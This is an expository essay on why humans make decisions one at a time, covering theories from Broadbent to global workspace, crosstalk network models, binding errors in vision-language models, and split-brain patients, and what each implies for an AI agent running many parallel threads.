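Broadbent's filter theory was soon questioned because people sometimes notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Anne Treisman responded by proposing that the filter only weakens what people ignore, as Marsh, Campbell and colleagues (2019) recount in *How the deployment of visual attention modulates auditory distraction*. Marsh and colleagues also tested whether distraction depends on a limited mental resource that all tasks share. Their volunteers memorised lists of seven letters while hearing sounds they had been told to ignore. Each item in the list was a large letter made of small ones, and memorising the small letters was harder. If the harder task used up more of a shared resource, less would be left for processing the sounds, and every kind of sound should become less distracting. A single burst of noise among repeated tones stopped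 being distracting, but a sequence of changing tones was as disruptive as ever. Marsh and colleagues think the changing tones interfere because the brain automatically tracks their order, which clashes with rehearsing the letters in order. If so, this interference comes from a conflict between two similar processes, not from a shortage of a shared resource.

Zheng and Meister raise the more basic objection that nobody has identified the limited resource. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister calls the psychology literature "almost comically unspecific" about what it is. The resource can't simply be neurons. A realistic simulation of the circuit that makes simple perceptual decisions needs only 2,000 of them, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs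 into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has about 5,000 times as many. Unreliable neurons don't explain the limit either, because a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can.

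This is a strong argument against a shortage of neurons as such, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of something that neurons are needed for. The 2,000-neuron circuit makes one kind of decision. A person choosing what to do next can draw on any memory and any goal, so a second decision-maker would need access to all of them too. Zheng and Meister themselves suggest that the prefrontal cortex may need its billion neurons to keep switching which information reaches the decision. (Making tea, by one count, involves 45 brief subtasks.) If they are right, a second copy of the switching machinery might need another billion neurons, which would make that machinery scarce. Tasks might also interfere with each other because they share circuits, as in the crosstalk account, however many neurons there are.

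If the human bottleneck exists only because a resource is scarce, it serves no purpose and removing it would do no harm. An agent driving fifty vans with a fixed supply of that resource would have to drive them slowly or in turn. With more of the resource, it could drive all fifty at full speed without its goals becoming less coherent.

### A brain that steered one body

Zheng and Meister suggest that humans inherited the bottleneck from early nervous systems, which probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. A sea creature following a smell could sense only the place it was in and had to settle on one direction, so it had no use for several lines of navigation at once. They argue that human thinking reuses the same machinery to move through ideas, and so still follows one path at a time.

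The evidence for this is indirect. Memory champions usually remember a string of digits or cards by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route, which suggests that spatial navigation is what the system does best. Parts of the cerebellum, long known for controlling movement, work with the prefrontal cortex on thinking. Slow behaviour may also be very old. From published measurements of a tethered fly turning to follow its surroundings, Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system carries. (That covers only one kind of turn, so a free-flying fly may do better.)

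*Human Consciousness* proposes that conscious thinking is a kind of behaviour in which a creature plays through its options without carrying them out. If thinking is rehearsed action, it might well be serial because action is. The body may also have set the pace of thought. Jiang describes a proposal by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki for why brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in size. Buzsáki's reasoning is that the brain has to send commands at a speed the muscles can use, and muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals.

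But evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to remove the limit, and Zheng and Meister point out that removing it would have been very useful. A chess player who could examine many lines of play at once would have a great advantage, as would a party guest who could follow every conversation. Either the limit is very hard to remove, or something else depends on it, in which case history is only part of the explanation.

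An animal with one body can still face several problems at once, such as having to eat while avoiding being eaten. Rogers, Zucca and Vallortigara reported in *Advantages of having a lateralized brain* (2004) that chicks whose brain hemispheres had specialised in the usual way could pick out grain from pebbles while watching for a model predator overhead. Chicks without that specialisation did worse when they had to do both at once. Natural selection can apparently produce some parallel processing when an animal needs it, even in a small brain.

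If the limit is inherited, people should still have it whatever equipment they get. A person with a perfect brain implant and fifty vans would still deal with the vans one at a time, and Zheng and Meister predict that brain implants will carry people's thoughts at only about 10 bits per second. An agent with a different history need not share the limit, and this explanation doesn't imply that the agent would be less unified without it.

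### One body can't do two incompatible things

In the 1980s, Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann suggested that people might need to select even if they have plenty of processing capacity. Allport's example was picking fruit. Many apples may be in view and within reach, but the position of just one has to guide the hand. A hand guided by the average position of two apples would reach between them and miss both. Because the hand can reach for only one apple at a time, selection is necessary even if the brain has fully processed every apple. Psychologists call this "selection for action".

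People can't do two sums at once, and the apple-picking example doesn't explain why, because sums don't require hands. *Procedural Control Versus Resources as Potential Origins of Human Hyper Selectivity* (Ansorge, Büsel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to mental procedures. To work out that bumblebees are insects, a person has to pick out the relevant term from "all bees are insects", pick out another from "a bumblebee is a bee", and compare them through the term they share. The person also has to check that each step has worked. Ansorge and colleagues compare this to a feedback loop, in which a controller checks its input against a target value until the purpose is fulfilled. They argue that people concentrate on one thing because it lets them tell whether the current step is succeeding.

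Their best evidence is that people are often more selective than any known limit requires. In one experiment, volunteers searched for a target that was always the same colour, or for one that could be either red or green. People can usually hold about four items in visual memory, so remembering two colours should have been easy. But the volunteers were slower with two colours, especially when the target's colour had changed since the previous trial. Ansorge and colleagues reanalysed the results of 32 volunteers who had alternated between the two versions. A coloured cue appeared before each target. When volunteers switched from searching for one colour to searching for both, a cue in the earlier colour attracted their attention, and they responded 22 milliseconds faster when it appeared in the target's position. A cue in the other target colour had no such effect, so they seem to have kept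 looking for one colour when the task required two.

Instructions alone can also make compatible actions compete. If a person has to press a left key for A and a right key for T, a T next to the A slows their response to the A, even though pressing both keys at once is physically easy. Ansorge and colleagues conclude that people treat the two keypresses as alternatives because the instructions describe them that way.

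Some findings count against the theory of Ansorge and colleagues. Other researchers have found that people can search for two colours at once, and Ansorge and colleagues acknowledge that experiments in which practice seems to remove the bottleneck fit both their theory and the resource theory poorly. The experiments that paid people to work in parallel are a bigger problem. Ansorge and colleagues suggest that people may process things serially out of habit, without noticing that it slows them down. But the volunteers of Yue and colleagues knew that working serially would cost them a bonus, and they still did it, even though the spoken response and the keypress didn't conflict physically. If a habit persists when people know about it and are paid to break it, it is hard to tell apart from a fixed limit.

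Even if selection for action doesn't fully explain the human queue, it is more relevant to coherence than the first two explanations, because it starts from the premise that incompatible acts must not both go ahead. It predicts that an agent needs to select wherever its acts could clash, and nowhere else. Each of the fifty vans has to turn either left or right, but the fifty choices can happen at the same time. Two vans need a joint decision only if they might collide, collect the same parcel or reverse into the same loading bay. A lock on the loading bay would prevent that last conflict without making the other 48 vans wait. If Ansorge and colleagues are right about procedures, each chain of reasoning also has to be checked one step at a time, but fifty chains, each with its own monitor, could still run side by side.

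### Several goals and one set of limbs

An agent whose actions never physically conflict can still neglect something important. Herbert Simon addressed this problem in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that computer programs pursue a single goal, whereas people nearly always have several motives at once. Simon replied that a serial processor could look after many goals if it had two extra mechanisms. One ends work on a goal when the result is good enough, or when time or patience has run out, so that the processor can move on to another. The other interrupts current work when something urgent comes up, such as a loud noise, hunger or an alarming thought. Simon argued that emotion does much of this interrupting.

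Suppose someone writing a letter smells smoke. Fear interrupts the writing, the person puts out the fire, and then they may go back to the letter. This works only if something checks for smoke while the person is writing. Simon's mostly serial agent therefore needs some background processing, or at least needs to check very often.

People seem to have interrupts of this kind. Examples include noticing one's own name across a room and being distracted by the noise burst in the experiment by Marsh and colleagues. The burst stopped distracting people when the memory task got harder, which the researchers attribute to people engaging more with the task. In Simon's terms, the more a person is concentrating, the more urgent something has to be to interrupt them, which is a sensible design for an agent that needs to finish tasks and still respond to danger.

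But Simon took the serial processor as given. He explained how an agent that does one thing at a time can serve many goals, but not why it should work that way. Having only two hands keeps people from writing a letter while putting out a fire, but it doesn't explain why they can't plan dinner while adding up a bill. An agent could even decide which goal to use its hands for next by comparing all its goals in parallel, much as a chess program compares its moves.

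If an agent has fifty vans and thirty deliveries, no delivery has to wait for a van, but if it has sixty deliveries, ten do. The 

queue depends on how many goals compete for how many bodies, so it shrinks as the agent gets more bodies. But more bodies also make interrupts harder to get right. If the agent discovers that its vans' brakes are faulty, the order to stop has to reach all fifty vans, including any that are busy with something else. And when two goals compete for one van, every part of the agent that might make the decision has to rank them the same way. Simon's account therefore gives a reason to want shared priorities and reliable interrupts in any agent, however many threads it runs.

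### A workspace that everything can read

The last explanation gives the bottleneck a positive function. Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed it into a model of the brain. In that model, specialised parts of the brain mostly can't access one another's results, and they compete to put something into the workspace for all the others to use. When a person consciously sees the word "lemon", they can say it, write it down, imagine the taste or count its letters, although a different part of the brain does each.

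A hub like this reduces wiring. Connecting each of 100 parts directly to every other part would take 9,900 one-way links, while connecting each part to a hub and back takes 200. But all the parts have to share the hub, and two messages sent at once could get mixed up. In Dehaene's model, the neurons that carry one message suppress those that carry the others, so the workspace holds only one message at a time.

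The theory's supporters point to what they call ignition. When people report seeing a word or picture that flashed up briefly, activity spreads suddenly through frontal and parietal areas about a third of a second later. When they miss it, the activity mostly fades out in the sensory areas. But in 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration that included supporters of rival theories, published a large test in *Nature* that challenged parts of the theory. The theory had predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, and the researchers generally didn't find it. They also found less information about some features of the picture in the prefrontal cortex than the theory predicted.

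Another part of the theory matters more for agency. In *The human Turing machine* (2011), Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues propose that the workspace lets a parallel brain carry out almost any step-by-step procedure, including new ones. One part of the brain does the first step and puts its result in the workspace, another uses that result to do the second, and so on. This would explain how people can follow a new recipe or card game rule straight away, even though evolution can't have provided a circuit for it.

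Sackur and Dehaene tested the idea in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). Volunteers saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five. When the digit flashed too briefly for people to see it consciously, they could still do either operation alone better than chance, but they couldn't do one after the other. So chaining seems to need something that single steps don't, plausibly conscious access to the digit. But the chain wasn't strictly serial even when people saw the digit clearly. The comparison began before the arithmetic had finished, and at first it used the original digit instead of the result.

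The steps of one procedure have to come in order because each needs the result of the one before, but a second procedure could run at the same time in a second workspace, as two programs can run on two processors. The brain may have only one workspace because a second set of long-range connections would require too many resources, which is another form of the resource explanation. Broadcasting also doesn't determine which content enters the workspace, so the loudest alarm could displace the most important plan.

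Adding bodies does less to remove the queue under this explanation than under the other four. With one workspace, the fifty vans could all drive familiar routes in parallel, but if floods blocked two roads in different towns, the agent would have to work out the detours one after the other. Each detour would then be available to every van at once. With a workspace in each van, the agent could work out both detours at the same time, but a van would know about the other flood only if it received a message. Some supporters of the theory might say that there were now fifty agents. If the vans exchanged news often enough, they could get most of the benefit of a broadcast without a single queue. The faster one van's decision could spoil another's, the more often they would need to exchange news. Researchers can try both arrangements in AI agents built on a workspace.

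## Computer models that link shared circuits to limits on multitasking

Jonathan Cohen and his colleagues have built computer models of the crosstalk account, in which people have to do some tasks one at a time because the tasks share circuits. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, illustrates the account with an experiment that Shaffer published in 1975. With a little practice, people could repeat speech aloud while typing a text they were reading. But they found it almost impossible to type the speech while reading the text aloud, even after a lot of practice.

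Both pairs of tasks use the ears, eyes, voice and hands, but they differ in what happens in between. Repeating speech needs only the sounds of words, and copying a text needs only their spelling. Taking dictation and reading aloud each need both, so the parts of the brain that represent sound and spelling would each have to handle two different words at once. (A defender of general capacity limits could reply that converting between sound and spelling simply takes more effort.)

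Musslick and colleagues argue that control, which directs behaviour towards the current goal, restricts multitasking to stop tasks from interfering with each other. They compare it to a traffic controller who could turn every light green but holds some vehicles back to prevent collisions. Many psychologists have instead concluded that control is itself in short supply, because people need it for the tasks they can't combine. Musslick and colleagues think this mistakes a response to the problem for its cause. In their analogy, the controller is a single decision point but has no bottleneck of its own.

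### Four tasks in a small network

In these models, a task is a rule that links one kind of input to one kind of response. Suppose a person sees the word GREEN printed in red ink and can respond by speaking or by pressing a red or green key. There are four tasks: name the colour ("red"), read the word aloud ("green"), press the key for the colour (red), and press the key for the word (green).

The network has input units for the colour and the word. These feed a hidden layer, which feeds output units for the voice and the hand. Another set of units, the task units, represents the instructions and boosts the hidden and output units that the current task needs.

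In the simplest design, the hidden layer has one pool of units for colours and one for words, and both pools connect to both the voice and the hand. If the network sees the word "green" printed in red and has to name the colour, the task units boost the colour pool and the voice, and the network says "red". If it also has to press the key for the word, the two tasks conflict even though they use different inputs and different responses, because the task units must boost both pools and both outputs. If each pool sends a signal of strength 1, the voice receives 1 for "red" and 1 for "green", and so does the hand. Nothing in the network records which signal belongs to which response. If reading is better practised and its signal has strength 2, the voice wrongly says "green".

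Doing one task at a time solves the problem, because the task units can then leave the other pool inactive. Another solution is to give each task its own hidden pool, connected to only one kind of output. For these four tasks, that takes eight hidden units instead of four, and sixteen connections instead of eight.

| Pair of tasks | Shared pools | Separate pools |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour, press for the word | Corrupt each other | Run together |
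| Read the word, press for the colour | Corrupt each other | Run together |
| Name the colour, read the word | Compete for the voice | Compete for the voice |
| Press for the colour, press for the word | Compete for the hand | Compete for the hand |
| Name the colour, press for the colour | Run together if both use the same colour | Run together if both use the same colour |
| Read the word, press for the word | Run together if both use the same word | Run together if both use the same word |

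Crosstalk also depends on what the person sees. If the word GREEN is printed in green ink, all the signals match, so even the shared pools produce the right answers.

### Counting compatible tasks with a graph

*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a graph problem. Each task is a node, and an edge joins two tasks that interfere. Tasks interfere if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. For example, naming the colour interferes with pressing a button for the word because the network has also learned to read words aloud, so the word activates a spoken response too. The maximum number of tasks that can run at once is the size of the largest set of nodes with no edges between them.

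With shared pools, all four tasks in the example interfere with each other, so only one can run at a time. Separate pools remove the interference that leaks through a third task. The edges between tasks that still interfere form a square, so at most two tasks, those at opposite corners, can run together.

Petri and colleagues checked the method on 480 networks that had each learned between 4 and 30 tasks. They recorded each network's average activity during each task and drew a graph with an edge between any two tasks whose activity patterns correlated above 0.8, which they counted as sharing a representation. The size of the largest set of tasks with no edges between them almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks the network could do at once with 90% accuracy. Measurements of single tasks can therefore predict which tasks will work together. But the researchers had fixed some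 connections so that tasks with the same input had to share hidden units, so the match confirms that sharing limits multitasking but doesn't show that networks would develop shared representations on their own.

### Whether a larger network helps

In *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014) asked how many tasks a network should run at once if it is free to run them all. Each task was a choice between two responses, and its inputs also fed the outputs of some other tasks. They searched for the control settings that gave the best overall performance. In one version of the model, each task gathered evidence until it reached a threshold, and the network earned rewards for fast, correct choices. In the results that Musslick and colleagues reproduce, when each task overlapped with 20% of the others, the best settings ran fewer than 14 tasks, even in a network with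 1,000.

This limit assumes that each task overlaps with 20% of the others, so the number of conflicts per task grows with the network, from 20 in a network of 100 tasks to 200 in a network of 1,000. Petri and colleagues show that if the number of conflicts per task stays fixed, the largest set of tasks that can run together grows in proportion to the network. A standard theorem about graphs implies that if N tasks have an average of k conflicts each, at least N/(k + 1) of them can run together. With five conflicts each, that is at least 167 tasks out of 1,000.

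But an agent can't always choose compatible tasks, because its situation often determines what it has to do. Suppose it must do ten tasks picked at random from 1,000. The chance that none of the ten conflict is about 1 in 23,000 if each task conflicts with 20% of the others, but about 80% if each conflicts with only five others. Petri and colleagues conclude that the number of tasks an agent can expect to do at once grows much more slowly than its network. However, they express this number as a fraction of the network's size, which must eventually fall if the agent faces a fixed number of tasks as its network grows.

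So size doesn't remove the limit by itself. The limit depends on how many conflicts each new task brings. The models also allow more multitasking than people seem capable of. Those of Feng and colleagues could run between 10 and 30 tasks at once across a wide range of settings, whereas people usually manage only one demanding task at a time. More realistic networks, with more possible responses and feedback between units, might have a lower limit.

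### Why share at all

Sharing circuits causes trouble, but it also helps a brain learn faster. For example, a network that has learned to tell red from green for naming colours can reuse the same hidden units to press keys. Sharing also makes control simpler. With three kinds of input and three kinds of response, shared pools need six control units, one for each kind of input and one for each kind of response, while separate pools need nine, one for each combination. With ten of each, the numbers are 20 and 100.

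Sagiv and colleagues worked out when faster learning is worth the loss of parallel work. Their agent faces 1,000 trials. On 70% of them it has one task, and on the rest it has two, three or four with equal probability. It can learn shared representations, which take less time to learn but force it to work serially, or separate ones, which let it do everything at once. Each correct response earns 1 point. When the agent works serially, the second task on a trial loses C points, the third loses 2C and the fourth 3C. The two options are equally good when

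C = 2 E[n] (1 − S₂/S₁) / E[n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of tasks on a trial and E means the average. S₁ and S₂ are the expected successes per task over all the trials with shared and separate representations, with later successes counting for less. In this example E[n] is 1.6 and E[n(n − 1)] is 2, so C is 1.6 × (1 − S₂/S₁). If separate representations take twice as long to learn, the break-even value of C is about 0.75. At that value, doing a second task adds a quarter of a point and doing a third subtracts half a point, yet shared representations still do as well as separate ones.

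That result depends heavily on how much the agent discounts later successes. Sagiv and colleagues describe the discounting in this example as weak, but a success on the last trial counts for only about 7% as much as one on the first. Without discounting, the break-even cost falls to about 0.4. If the agent also had 10,000 trials instead of 1,000, it would fall to about 0.03. Sharing circuits therefore suits an agent that has to become competent quickly, while an agent that will do the same tasks for a long time should use separate ones. This fits the way people need their full attention to drive at first but can later hold a conversation while driving.

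*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in a deep network. A simulated drone flew over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. It received a GPS position and a camera image, and from either one it could report a location in the image or a type of object. That makes four tasks, of which at most two can run together. The researchers varied the share of hidden units the tasks had in common from 0% to 100%. With more overlap, the network learned faster but made more errors when it did two tasks at once. Even with no overlap, it made some extra errors when doing two tasks at once, so shared units weren't the only source of interference.

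When the network spent up to 90% of its training doing two tasks at once, it learned more slowly, but its representations of the tasks became more distinct. Ravi and colleagues then built an agent that chose, over 5,000 trials, between training on one task at a time and training on two at once. The agent didn't know in advance how large the penalty for working serially would be. It trained on one task at a time less often when the penalty was larger.

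The same paper mentions that running a separate copy of the trained network for each task would avoid the limit, an option no brain has. Each copy keeps everything the network learned from sharing but has its own activity, so nothing in one can corrupt another. Ravi and colleagues consider this inefficient because memory and computation grow with the number of tasks. AI companies nevertheless do something similar when they run many subagents on the same model. Separate copies keep crosstalk from garbling each action, but they don't make the actions serve the same goal. If fifty copies drove the fifty delivery vans, no copy would confuse its own van's route with another's, but two of them could still send their vans to the same loading bay.

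### From model networks to human brains

The simulations show that an agent can have good reason to work serially even when none of its resources are scarce. Feng and colleagues put no limit on how many tasks control could switch on at once, and the best policy was still to run only a few. The simulations can't show that people queue their choices for this reason, because a network with a real shortage could behave the same way.

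Shaffer's experiment is some evidence that crosstalk matters in people, since changing which input went with which response affected performance so much. Musslick and colleagues also point out that working memory, a popular candidate for the scarce resource, holds at least two items by most estimates, while people can usually do only one demanding task at a time. But their own theory has a similar problem if realistic networks can run ten tasks at once.

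The standard experiment with a tone and a letter is harder to explain. People respond to the tone by voice and to the letter by hand. These tasks are much like the pair that Shaffer's volunteers could combine, yet people are still slower to make the second response. Crosstalk could explain the delay if the two tasks share some representation that isn't obvious. But if theorists can assume hidden overlap wherever people slow down, no result could count against the crosstalk theory. To avoid this, Petri and colleagues suggest using brain imaging to record the activity pattern for each task alone, drawing the interference graph, and predicting which pairs people will be able to combine. Failed predictions would then be evidence against the theory.

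### Mixed-up objects in AI models

Transformers have something like Ravi's copies. A transformer applies the same weights to every token in parallel, but each token has its own activity, so two words don't have to share one set of hidden units the way they would in the small network above. Crosstalk can still arise when a model has to gather information about several things at once, and researchers have found it in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

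The interference appears as the binding problem. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. A system that represents colours and shapes separately has to keep track of which go together, and if it fails, it may report a red circle that isn't there. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on studying AI with the methods of cognitive science, describes a pattern characteristic of this problem, in which items interfere more with each other the more features they share. Both people and vision-language models make such errors.

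Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They found that objects that shared one feature had partly similar representations. If the model had a separate representation for every combination of colour and shape, its representation of a green T would be no more similar to that of a green L than to that of a red H. When the model searched for a green T, it directed most of its attention to objects that shared a feature with the target.

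The researchers then trained one version of the model to answer immediately and another to point to the objects first, by writing out their coordinates, shapes and colours one at a time. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. When the pictures contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the pointing version kept working. The immediate version had apparently learned a shortcut that fitted its training pictures. In a counting test, both versions trained on pictures with up to ten objects. With more objects, the immediate version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version still did well. The counting result is weaker evidence, since a model that never had to answer "eleven" in training may just have learned not to. On real photographs, pointing also helped with counts above the training range, but both versions struggled even within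 it.

Pointing gives a model more computation steps as well as a serial procedure, so the improvement might not come from seriality alone. Evidence from Molmo, another open model, suggests that serial attention does matter. As Molmo writes each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrates on the matching object. When researchers replaced that attention pattern with the pattern for another object, Molmo became more likely to write the other object's coordinates.

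Models can also bind features without pointing. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models keep track of objects with spatial indices, which label positions regardless of what is there. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism, so better labels might reduce the errors without making the model look at objects one by one.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, argue that some interference is unavoidable in any system that generalises. In their simplest model, a system treats two items as similar if they are close enough, and otherwise as unrelated. Let b be the share of all possible items that count as similar to a given one. The system holds n items in mind, sees one of them again, and has to say which it was. If other items also seem similar, it guesses among them, so its chance of being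 right is

p = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

For large n this is close to 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items halves the accuracy. A small b makes identification easier but generalisation harder. To test generalisation, Nurisso and colleagues show the system a new item and ask which of two known items is closer to it. The chance of success is ½ + b − b², which is highest when b is one half.

| Share of items that count as similar (b) | Generalising from two items | Identifying one of 2 | Identifying one of 4 | Identifying one of 8 |
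|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

The evidence from language models supports the theory's premise more than its conclusion. Nurisso and colleagues asked three small models which of two people was born closer to a given year. The models did worse when that year was far from both birth years, which fits a limited range of similarity. But the test didn't measure how accuracy falls as the number of items grows. The theory also leaves out representations built from separate features, such as colour and shape, the kind Haputhanthri and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL.

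These experiments used small open models, so the errors may be rarer in the best current ones. They also tested several objects within one task, while the crosstalk account is about several tasks. A model with multiple streams, like those of Su and colleagues, would test the account more directly, because it produces a token for every stream in the same forward pass. If the account is right, two streams should interfere more when their tasks use similar representations, and training on both tasks at once should reduce the interference.

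## Split-brain patients and octopuses: agents with weak central links

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain's cortex. The operation provides a natural test of whether a person needs one well-connected decision-maker to act as one agent. If so, these patients should act at cross purposes. Octopuses provide another test, because most of their neurons are in their arms.

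### What the operation disconnects

Information from one side of the body goes first to the opposite hemisphere. The hemispheres then share it, mostly through the corpus callosum (Miller and Brincat, 2025). The right hemisphere receives the left half of the visual field and controls the left hand, while in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. Split-brain surgery spares the structures beneath the cortex and, in many patients, some smaller bundles of nerve fibers between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere may also keep some control over the upper arm on its own side, though not over the fingers.

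Patients seem so normal after the cut that doctors once thought it did almost nothing. In the 1940s, Akelaitis tested more than two dozen people with partial or complete cuts and found no consistent deficits, as *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969) recounts. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen overturned that view in the 1960s by presenting things to one hemisphere at a time, either flashing a picture to one side of where the patient was looking or putting an object in one hand, out of sight. Patients could name things on the right. They denied seeing things on the left but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog", draws a fire with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog.

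### Hands that work against each other

Some patients' hands work against each other, a plain failure of coherence at a given moment. Mark (2025), in *Alien Hand*, reviews cases since 1900, including people who put clothes on with one hand while taking them off with the other. One driver steered safely with one hand while the other grabbed at the wheel. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, mention a patient who put groceries in a cart with one hand and returned them to the shelf with the other.

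Conflict between the hands usually doesn't last. After a sudden brain injury, it tends to begin within days or weeks and end within a year. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes MS, a woman with no history of epilepsy, who lost the middle of her corpus callosum to a burst aneurysm at 48. For months, one hand would shut the wardrobe while the other was trying to open it. Two and a half years later, this happened only occasionally, under stress. But the conflict can persist. Mark cites a series of 15 surgical patients, three of whom had lasting symptoms. All three were left-handed and had some language in both hemispheres.

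Reuter-Lorenz and Miller think conflict between a split-brain patient's hemispheres fades because each can inhibit the other's responses, which lets the more capable one take over a task. If so, patients regain coherence even though the connection between their hemispheres is not restored.

Mark suggests that when the hands fight, the silent hemisphere may just be reacting impulsively to what the other hand does, rather than acting as a second agent with its own goals. In several published cases, the left hand rushed to do something that the examiner had asked the right hand to do. A hand that shuts a wardrobe may be responding to an open door, with no lasting aim of keeping it closed. On this reading, the callosum normally helps to suppress stray actions, which is different from choosing between goals.

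*Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes a stranger case, a patient with a disease that damages the callosum. When asked to do something with both hands, the patient did it, and then both hands worked together to undo it. Then the first action started again. The patient's hands were coordinated throughout, but their successive actions cancelled each other out. Doing one coordinated thing at a time is evidently not enough to keep behavior coherent over time, although the disease may have damaged more than the callosum.

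### One task for each hemisphere

The most direct test of the bottleneck is to give each hemisphere its own task. *Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients* (Pashler, Luck and colleagues, 1994) did this with four patients. A light flashed on one side and then the other, and the patient made a choice about each flash with the hand on the same side. If each hemisphere could choose responses independently, the second response should not have been delayed. But all four patients showed a delay very similar to the normal one. Pashler and colleagues concluded that structures beneath the cortex, which the surgeons had not cut, must be critical to putting the choices in order.

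That conclusion assumes that the patients were waiting to choose. In 1998, Ivry, Franz, Kingstone and Johnston tested this assumption in one patient by varying whether the two hands followed consistent rules. Inconsistent rules considerably slowed people with an intact callosum but had little effect on the patient, whose slowdown shrank when the gap between stimuli was short. As with the faint letter in the standard experiment, a slowdown that shrinks at short gaps probably arises before the queue. The patient seemed to choose both responses in parallel and then wait before making the second. The wait could be due to a bottleneck in starting movements or to the patient deliberately holding back.

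In *Parallel Response Selection after Callosotomy*, Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry (2008) presented both stimuli at once and gave neither task priority, much as Schumacher and colleagues had done with their students. People with an intact callosum were still clearly worse at two tasks than at one, especially when the two hands had to make incompatible responses. In the split-brain patients, both effects were much smaller. Hazeltine and colleagues suggest that the earlier delays may have come from the instruction to put one task first.

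A latent bottleneck could still explain this, but the same procedure caused large interference in the comparison group, so the bottleneck would have to be latent only in the patients. Brain recordings from another patient, AC, who had lost the back part of his corpus callosum, also suggest that he chose the two responses in parallel. His second response was delayed, as is usual in this kind of task, but a brain wave that is normally delayed with it was hardly delayed at all.

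On balance, the evidence now favours Hazeltine and colleagues. Much of the ordinary difficulty of choosing two hand movements seems to come from the connection between the hemispheres, which fits the crosstalk account well. The small difficulty that remains may still come from below the cortex.

Each reading counts against one of the strong claims about bottlenecks. If the bottleneck survives beneath the cortex, it doesn't stop some patients' hands from working against each other, so a bottleneck isn't sufficient for coherence. If patients can choose two responses at once and still lead orderly lives, a bottleneck isn't necessary. The first argument is incomplete because nobody seems to have measured the delay in a patient whose hands were still in conflict, and the second because pressing two keys at once is very different from pursuing two plans at once.

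### Drawing two shapes at once

Most people struggle to draw a circle with one hand and a square with the other. *Dissociation of Spatial and Temporal Coupling in the Bimanual Movements* (Franz, Eliassen and colleagues, 1996) compared a split-brain patient, J.W., with three men of about his age. A line appeared briefly on each side of a screen, and participants had to draw each line with the hand on that side, going back and forth for ten seconds.

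When one hand drew a horizontal line and the other a vertical one, the comparison group's lines came out distorted. One man in the group could hardly draw a straight line on 72% of his trials. J.W., a split-brain patient, did better when the directions differed than when they matched. In a second task, with three-sided figures, the comparison group took about 160 ms longer to start when the hands had to start in different directions, while J.W. took no longer. The researchers also tested J.W., another patient and two comparison subjects on 50 pairs of shapes. Four judges rated the patients' drawings better than the comparison subjects' on 63% of trials and worse on 27%.

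But J.W.'s hands kept the same rhythm. They changed direction within 10 ms of each other more than 95% of the time, although nobody had told him to synchronise them. In other experiments, split-brain patients who couldn't see their hands were virtually unable to turn two knobs in different rhythms. The operation had separated the paths of the hands but not their timing. Franz and colleagues list three possible causes of the shared timing: sensations from the moving arms that reach both hemispheres, a single processor that issues the final commands, or structures beneath the cortex.

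Losing the connection therefore made the patients better at two unrelated tasks, but it hinders tasks in which both hands serve one purpose. In *A causal role for the posterior corpus callosum in bimanual coordination*, researchers temporarily numbed the fibres at the back of the callosum. Reaches with both hands to a common target became less synchronised, but reaches to separate targets became more accurate. The link apparently helps two limbs cooperate but interferes when they have different jobs.

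### The dispute over how divided patients are

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account with results from two patients. According to Discover, both reported seeing their whole visual field and controlling their whole body, and neither felt any less unified than before surgery. But one of them couldn't tell whether two pictures, one on each side, were the same. His accuracy depended on where a picture appeared, but not on whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious agent in control.

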